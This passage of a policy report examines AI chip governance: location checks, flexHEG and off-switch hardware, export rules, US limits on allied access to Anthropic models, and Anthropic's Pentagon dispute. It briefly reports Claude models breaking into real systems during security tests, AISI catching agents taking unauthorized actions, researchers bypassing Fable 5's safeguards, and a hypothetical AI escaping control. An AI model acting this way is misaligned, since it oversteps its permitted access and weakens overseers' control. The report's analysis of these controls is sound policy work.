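The Chinese regulator had some reason to connect tracking with shutdown, because the two were linked in both Foster's first plan and the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. A foreign buyer also has little way to confirm that a later firmware update will not add a shutdown function to a chip that now only reports its location. Pakistani officials had a similar suspicion about American technology for their warheads.

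After the complaint, Washington decided to allow sales of the H200, another Nvidia chip, to China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) thought that those sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term, but that they did not appear to be weakening China's push to build its own chips.

That push had begun before the complaint and had other causes, including the export bans. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. China's government wanted to replace American chips whether or not they were tracked, so China offers little evidence for the industry's warning that tracking drives customers away. Buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf would be a better test, since they can choose between suppliers.

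### What a location check misses

A Chinese company can use a chip without moving it to China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a server in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and the chip's location would be the same in both cases. Scott told the Banking Committee that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

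The Megaspeed case may have involved both smuggling and remote use. McGuire, drawing on New York Times reporting, writes that in late 2023 the company had no customers, almost no money and no experience of running data centres. It then secured a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally a Singapore company. Location checks might have detected any chips that left for China, but not the remote use of chips by a Chinese customer while they stayed in an approved data centre. The rules of 16 November 2026 prohibit Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips that they are not allowed to buy, but enforcing this requires information about customers.

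The Act covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it leaves out American developers. A company in Texas could train a dangerous model on a million chips without any check under it. McGuire notes that even a Chinese-owned company in the United States can buy advanced chips without a licence, and the Act would not require a security mechanism on those chips until they went abroad. Location checks also would not have prevented accidents such as Claude models breaking into three organizations' systems during security tests, which would have happened wherever the chips were.

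Location checks could still indirectly make accidents less likely. If smuggling supplies enough chips for one or two leading supercomputers, stopping it could reduce the number of developers able to build the most dangerous systems. The remaining developers might also have more time to be careful, but this would help only if they used the time for safety, which the Act does not require.

Some supporters see location checks as a first step. In May 2025, the month the bill was introduced, Foster (2025) described a broader plan to an AI safety audience in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. The plan combined circuits that prove a chip's location with licences that expire and international cooperation on licensing chips. Rehman proposes a smaller change to the House bill, which lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced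 chip. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

The institutional part of this argument is plausible. A safety agency that wanted to know who could train a very large model would benefit from a register of chips, a network of trusted servers and officials experienced in investigating failed checks. Building these first to combat smuggling would save time later. However, the register is optional, and a register of exports would leave out the chips that American developers use at home.

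The argument is weaker for hardware. Rules about dangerous training runs would need chips that can prove what they are running, which is much harder than proving where they are. The Act orders a study of stronger mechanisms, but the House committee changed the duty to require them into an option. Chipmakers could also comply with the Act by using timed pings, without adding any hardware that a later safety rule could use. IAPS found that software alone could probably handle these pings on chips in the near future, and Transformer quotes an expert who says the necessary key is already inside Nvidia's processors.

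## Chips designed to hold every party to the same rules

The Chip Security Act would check the chips that American companies sell abroad and leave American developers alone. Some researchers want chips that restrict their sponsor as much as its rivals. The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which the researcher David Dalrymple conceived. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part report on it, dated April 2025.

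The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), argues that governments racing to build AI will not accept limits unless they can check that their rivals are keeping to them, but that thorough inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. An impartial inspector could solve this, but the major powers would struggle to agree on one, so the report proposes having the chip itself do the inspector's job.

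### A second processor in a sealed case

In a flexHEG, the AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Data and instructions reach the chip through this processor, which can record what the chip does, sign statements about it, and block work that breaks a rule. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything that others would believe. The system could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

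The design would be open, so any government could check it for hidden functions. The rules would be in firmware, and the guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if the agreed parties had signed it. It could also stop the chip if the owner missed a required update, which might be due every three months.

Governments could use the device in two ways. Under a verification agreement, chip owners prove what they have done, though they can refuse and risk retaliation. Under an enforced ruleset, the chip blocks forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, explains that verification needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering, while enforcement needs one that disables the chip before an attacker can get past the rules.

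The design is meant to address loss of control over AI, among other dangers. States could use it to limit the size of training runs, or to require tests during training and halt a model that became too capable.

### Proving that no training run is too large

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. One of them has a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. These invented chips could reach the limit in about 12 days, and could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in a 30-day month. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could count the operations behind a model:

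1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor starts a count at zero.
2. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When a chip sends results to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a list of the chips that contributed and the number of operations each has performed.
4. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip.
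5. When the finished model leaves the data centre, the processors add up the list and sign a statement that the total is below 10^26. The other state does not see the exact total or the model.

A list avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but with only a running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

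The signed statement covers one model. The state also has to account for all of its computing capacity to show that it has not secretly trained a larger one. The month's records might show 1.6 × 10^26 operations spent answering customers' questions, 0.6 × 10^26 on a permitted training run, and idle time worth 0.4 × 10^26. These add up to the data centre's full capacity of 2.6 × 10^26, which leaves no room for a hidden run. If records for 1.2 × 10^26 operations were missing, the state could have used that capacity to break the agreement.

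Someone trying to cheat might stop a run just below the limit, then feed the partly trained model into a supposedly new run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor examine outside data, or holding the data for three months before use. They estimate that with the delay, a run ten times the limit would take at least 30 months.

### An off-switch in thousands of places

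*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a simpler device that would be hard to remove. Thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across the chip would each control an essential function, such as addition or data routing.

Each block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to an authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence for that number, and the block adds to its allowance after checking the signature. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. An old licence cannot be reused because the random number is different each time.

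The chip needs repeated permission to run because its owner could block an order to stop. To get around the licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

A flexHEG can examine a workload, whereas this off-switch checks only for a licence. Governments could still enforce a limit on training by withholding licences until inspectors were satisfied, but the inspectors would need another way to find out what the chips had been doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it would also interrupt harmless work on the same system.

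### Who signs the licence

Petrie leaves open who would authorize use, and suggests a national regulator or the members of an international agreement. The circuit only checks signatures against the keys built into it, so the same design can serve one government or several. With three governments, the options are:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Who can stop the chips by refusing to sign |
|---|---|
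| One named government | That government alone |
| Any one of the three | All three together |
| Any two of the three | Any two together |
| All three | Any one of them |

In general, if a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chips.

An export-control agency would want its own government to be the one named as signer. Accepting a signature from any of the three governments protects each country from being cut off by the others, but it also lets a government license its own violations. Requiring all three signatures restrains everyone, but it lets each government shut down the others' data centres. If two of the countries are close allies, they could use a two-signature rule to control the third.

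Joint control by allies can look much like unilateral control to a rival. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want access to large-scale computing to depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations", which would give China no say in those rules.

Requiring more signatures to change the rules gives more protection against new restrictions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, suggests that a small group of major states should all have to sign a change. But if firmware expires every three months, one of those states could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign any update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the old rules. If an extension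 needed too few signatures, a state that had agreed to stricter rules could secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres.

### What a location check lacks

Several signatures would not turn a location check into a mutual guarantee, which has other requirements as well.

| Requirement | Location check under the Chip Security Act | Mutual guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the workload | None | A signed record of the computing behind each model |
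| Trust by the other side | The US government chooses the acceptable methods | Both sides examine the design, the factory and sample chips |
| Coverage of domestic chips | Exported chips only | AI data centres in every participating country |
| Resistance to the key holder | Whoever can sign new firmware may be able to change the check | No single party can change the rules |

Winning the other side's trust may be the hardest of these. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and warn that a flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot. They suggest designing the device jointly, so engineers from each side have to justify every choice to the other. Alternatively, each device could contain one processor from each bloc and lock itself if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures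 for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, testing one in every 1,000 would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance would fall to about 1%. Such sampling may be enough to prevent large secret training runs, but a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model.

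Chips without guarantee processors are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous models come to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Seven of the eight treaty proposals they compare include on-site inspectors, and four include on-chip verification.

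### Who is paying, and what exists

Location checks are the subject of a bill in Congress and a product from Nvidia, while much of the known support for mutual guarantees has come from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for Blake Borgeson, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the fund asked for research to show that multilateral, privacy-preserving mechanisms were feasible. Longview Philanthropy covers both approaches in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, asking for work on licences and on ways for chip owners to prove what they have run.

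ARIA is a government research funder with no power to mandate a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security has regulatory power, but its interest in hardware that limits training comes from export controls.

Neither the flexHEG nor the embedded off-switch is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. It lists both designs as ways to count operations on a chip, a mechanism it places on the third step, for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most were generally the least mature. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use, but this is only one component of the system.

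Petrie and Aarne thought that an outside programme costing $10–100 million could develop a working version. If it were easy to add to existing equipment, deployment might take two to four years. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, designing those chips and having them displace older ones in advanced AI work would take about 3.7 to 7.9 years. The report's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, which looks unrealistic given Ansari's findings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that even after every new chip has such a mechanism, older chips will stay in use for a substantial period.

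### Cheating, cost and abuse

Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they do not know how much that would cost per chip. Ansari thinks perfect protection is unrealistic, so a treaty should aim for enclosures that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This is reasonable for verification, since a state would struggle to hide thousands of broken seals, but it is less useful against a smuggler who does not care whether anyone later notices.

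A state that could not defeat the enclosure might still leave the agreement by making chips without one. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when that would be tempting. They give the agreement a value of 1 and winning an AI race a value of *W*. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins, cheating is worthwhile when *W*(1 − *p*)*q* is greater than 1. With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 74%. If *W* rises to 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a small head start could be enough to tempt a state. The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, so a government that thought it could live with losing would be more willing to cheat.

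Cost may be a smaller obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% normally and 5% to satisfy regulations. But Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that governments could also abuse the system, and suggest requiring several states to approve each rule and always allowing small-scale computing. O'Gara and colleagues worry about surveillance. The off-switch is also a risk, because anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips.

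A state might also secretly break the controls on its own chips and then veto every change to the rules, so that they bind only its rivals. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to major powers. They expect a verification agreement to be more stable, because a state that discovers cheating can immediately stop complying too.

Even a perfect flexHEG would not prevent every accident. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip running a search for software vulnerabilities cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. Similarly, when Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, their chips would have been running much the same computation as for simulated targets.

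### Could a chip built for export control be converted?

Petrie and colleagues want export controls to support the first steps. They recommend that export rules require location checks, encryption, and a way to wipe or disable chips that a foreign government tries to seize. Years of use would expose flaws in these features. If the major powers later decided to cooperate, perhaps after an AI system had tried to escape human control, they could use the existing equipment as a stopgap while they designed a replacement together.

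Much of the engineering would carry over, including signed records, tamper-evident seals and methods for counting operations. Transferring control of the keys would be harder, and would depend on the design. A flexHEG update can change who has to sign future updates, so a government could use its last update to hand control to a group. In Petrie's off-switch, the manufacturer builds the public keys permanently into the circuit. If the only key was American, the United States could divide the matching private key among several governments, but the others would have no way to be sure it hadn't kept a copy. To allow for joint control, the manufacturer would have to include the other governments' keys before selling the chip, which an export-control agency has little reason to request.

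Other countries would also have more reason to distrust chips that had been used for years to enforce American licences. Chinese and Pakistani officials already suspected American technology of hiding remote controls. A mutual agreement would also have to cover the chips that China makes for itself, which American export rules do not. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding guarantee processors to existing machines by replacing the network card, partly for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips.

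Distrust of one generation of chips need not be permanent. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work about three or four years after the next generation appears. The two sides could therefore keep the methods and replace the hardware, which seems more realistic than converting chips already in use. The United States might still refuse to lift its export controls in return. O'Gara and colleagues think it might first need extremely high confidence in the new mechanisms, so China could be asked to accept inspection of its data centres while the ban on selling it chips remained.

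Later cooperation would be easier if the chips started with verification rather than an off-switch. According to Petrie and colleagues, a flexHEG that only verifies gives governments no new power to coerce chip owners, although the worry about later firmware updates would remain.

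## Controls on allied countries' access to chips and models

Chips that would restrict every government equally are still only designs, but the United States already uses controls that restrict its allies. In 2025 it announced caps on the AI chips most of its partners could buy, then dropped them before they applied. In 2026 it cut all foreigners off from two American models for 18 days. The nearest nuclear precedent is the lock on American nuclear weapons held by NATO allies. The official who grants export licences controls access to chips, and the company that runs the servers controls access to models, along with any official who can give that company orders.

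### Caps on about 120 countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, came out a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France and Japan, from the restrictions, set caps for about 120 countries, and barred adversaries such as China and Russia from buying the chips.

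The rule counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though there were several ways to get more.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent |
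|---|---|
| Anyone placing small orders | 1,700 a year, outside the national cap |
| The country as a whole | 50,000 through 2027 |
| A country that signed a technology security agreement with the United States | 100,000 through 2027 |
| A local company that the bureau had approved | 320,000 through 2027 |
| An approved American cloud company | 7% of its worldwide AI computing in any one such country |

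To get approval, a company had to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model.

The list of 18 divided both NATO and the European Union. Seventeen EU members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier, and the European Commission objected publicly on the day of the announcement.

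The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps never stopped a sale. The administration promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes, but took 18 months to remove the old text. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in 2026, critics blamed the incomplete withdrawal for a loophole that could let chip factories in Asia supply unvetted middlemen again.

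### The rules at the end of 2026

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule has no worldwide tiers or national caps. It restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China and much of the Middle East, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

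Poland is therefore better off than under the diffusion rule, while Singapore still needs licences. But one part of the new rule applies in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre in Warsaw could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, but not 1,000. The restriction stays with the chips after the sale, so it also covers an owner who finds a Chinese customer years later.

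*U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, can decide which buyers need more safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### A deal with the United Arab Emirates

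Two days after it abandoned the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced a deal with the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Under the diffusion rule's basic cap, the country could have imported about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027.

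The White House said the Emirates had agreed to align their national security regulations with American ones and to protect the technology from diversion. They also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Lutnick said American companies would run the Abu Dhabi data centres, which resembles American custody of nuclear weapons stationed in NATO countries.

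Licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them in its announcement.

The Commerce Department can enforce the conditions by refusing the next licence. This threat is strong while G42 is still waiting for most of its chips, but it weakens as the data centres fill up. American operators, who answer to American courts, can also turn away suspicious customers. G42's own chips are harder to control after delivery, since the governments announced nothing that would let Washington switch them off.

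### Who could use Mythos

A government can withhold a model more easily than a chip, because users never possess the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and limited it to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, published by The Decoder, counts 12 American technology companies in the programme's inner circle, and 40 other organizations. The number of organizations later grew to about 200, including the US government.

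Britain was the favoured ally. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to the model in April. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the country had "taken action based on our findings". Of the eight European cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked about the model, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model directly.

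The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber AI model, without success. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not claim autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see", according to Clawdbytes' *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI was meanwhile sharing its own cybersecurity model with the Commission.

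It is unclear whether Washington was deciding at that stage. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* says the Commission was told to seek American permission, but Yon-Courtin raised American interference only as a possibility. According to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, a Commission spokesman credited "bilateral co-operation" with the company when it offered access in June, and the two sides had yet to settle how much access Anthropic would get to the EU's own systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was to be the first EU body to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

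### Eighteen days without access

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

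Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the security company Dragos, kept access to the older Preview, but that ENISA lost access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the shutdown stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Officials could reasonably want a pause while they assessed how serious the problem was, but the argument for one did not depend on nationality, because the bypass works for Americans as well as foreigners. The eventual remedy was a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of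 cases, regardless of who uses it.

The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, then applied the order to citizens of every foreign country. The essay also argues that answering a user's question may not count as exporting a model, because the user never sees the weights. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

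Lutnick restored access in stages. A letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction (Mayer Brown, 2026), and Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organizations. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. But ENISA did not get access until September, three months after the first partners received Mythos 5, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

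By then Britain was losing its advantage. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organizations had early access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the company did not explain why, and that British officials thought American companies were aligning themselves with the Trump administration. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month the White House asked for an American review before AISI tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models. The White House reversed the decision in October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which relies on newspaper accounts.

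The October reversal restored AISI's access but gave the institute no right to keep that access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

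### What allies did about it

Europeans described the June shutdown as a "wake-up call", the phrase in the original headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Politicians had used the same words when Anthropic left Europe out in the spring. The largest spending plans predate both episodes. In February 2025, a month after the diffusion rule, the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilize €200 billion in public and private money. It includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That September ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral.

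These plans protect Europe against only some American controls. A European model on a European server would have kept working on 12 June. But a gigafactory needs chips, and the best ones are American. One gigafactory in Poland would have needed twice the country's basic chip allowance under the diffusion rule. Over the next few years, Europe could therefore more realistically replace American models than American chips, though it would have to accept weaker models if its own developers could not match Mythos.

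### Which safety requirements came with the controls

The chip controls included almost no AI safety requirements. The diffusion rule set conditions on theft and diversion, but did not require anyone to test how a model behaved or to report an accident. The November 2026 rule deals with who rents the chips. The conditions that the two governments announced for the Emirates cover diversion, security and investment, but not testing or model behaviour.

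The settlement over Fable 5 did include testing. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It includes giving government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and promptly reporting serious ways around its safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria and offered no appeal.

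These promises mostly concern people who misuse a model. Testers with early access might notice a model acting on its own, but neither list requires Anthropic to report an accident such as the break-ins during its security tests. The promises also apply only to the US government, so an ally that depends on the same model has no right to the results.

Allied testers had been looking for unauthorized actions by AI agents, and in August 2026 AISI caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking such actions in its laboratory, according to The Next Web. The following month, AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called that a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The American institute could still test the model, but withholding it from AISI excluded some of the people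 most likely to find a fault.

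## Usage rules for AI models: foreign users and the Pentagon

Anthropic was turning customers away long before the export order of June 2026 made it lock out all foreigners. It banned users in China, closed accounts for misuse, and wrote limits into its terms of use, including its terms for the US military. American officials have wanted tighter limits on foreign users, but when Anthropic insisted on two limits on the Pentagon's use, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

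### Keeping foreign users out

To turn a user away, a company has to know who the user is. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, may know little more than a customer's email address and payment card. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do. The rule would have required companies to collect each customer's name, address and payment details, identify the account's real owner, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

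The November 2026 licence requirement for renting computing power to Chinese companies gives exporters some reason to find out who a data centre's customers are. But a smuggler who can set up a shell company in Malaysia to buy chips can also use one to rent them.

Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). In September 2025 the company extended the ban to businesses controlled from China, wherever they operate, including any more than half owned by a Chinese company. Until then, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. The extended ban is based on ownership rather than use, so it also excludes a subsidiary that only wants help with its invoices.

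Usage monitoring tracks what the customer does. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. This is possible because the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so every request passes through them.

### Sixteen million exchanges

Monitoring is also the main defence against distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is often legitimate, and the leading laboratories distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

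On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

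The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Such accounts are hard to pick out one at a time. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so a company that closed every flagged account would lose almost five honest customers for every fraudulent account it closed.

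Looking for groups of accounts works better than checking each one separately. According to TechInformed, Anthropic found that the campaigns used clusters of fraudulent accounts with a consistent technical design. Thousands of accounts that share payment methods or send similar questions at the same time stand out, even if each looks ordinary alone. A developer can also make answers less useful for training, for example by showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

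The evidence for the accusation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories, and none of the three had responded when TechInformed published its article. Fortune (2026) asked where the line lies between wrongdoing and standard industry practice. Using false identities to get around a ban is easier to condemn than distillation itself.

Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's revenue, but it also has some value for safety. Anthropic can monitor Claude and cut off a user who plans a cyberattack. It can't do either when a model trained to copy Claude's abilities runs on someone else's servers, and that model's developer may not have added safeguards.

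The US government has generally wanted more control over foreign users, and the June order went much further than Anthropic's own ban. But the November rule and Senator Scott's complaint to the Banking Committee both concern remote use of chips. Neither deals directly with distillation, because someone distilling Claude needs only an account and doesn't rent chips from Anthropic.

### Two limits for the Pentagon

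American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the relationship, mostly from undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department's security agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

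Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than those for the public. They allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target, decide the conditions for attack were met, and launch the weapon by itself.

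In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

The company's reasons were partly about accidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He thought that in surveillance Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also objected that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, a problem better engineering would not solve.

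The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called illegal, nor autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide how the models could be used.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without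 the restrictions.

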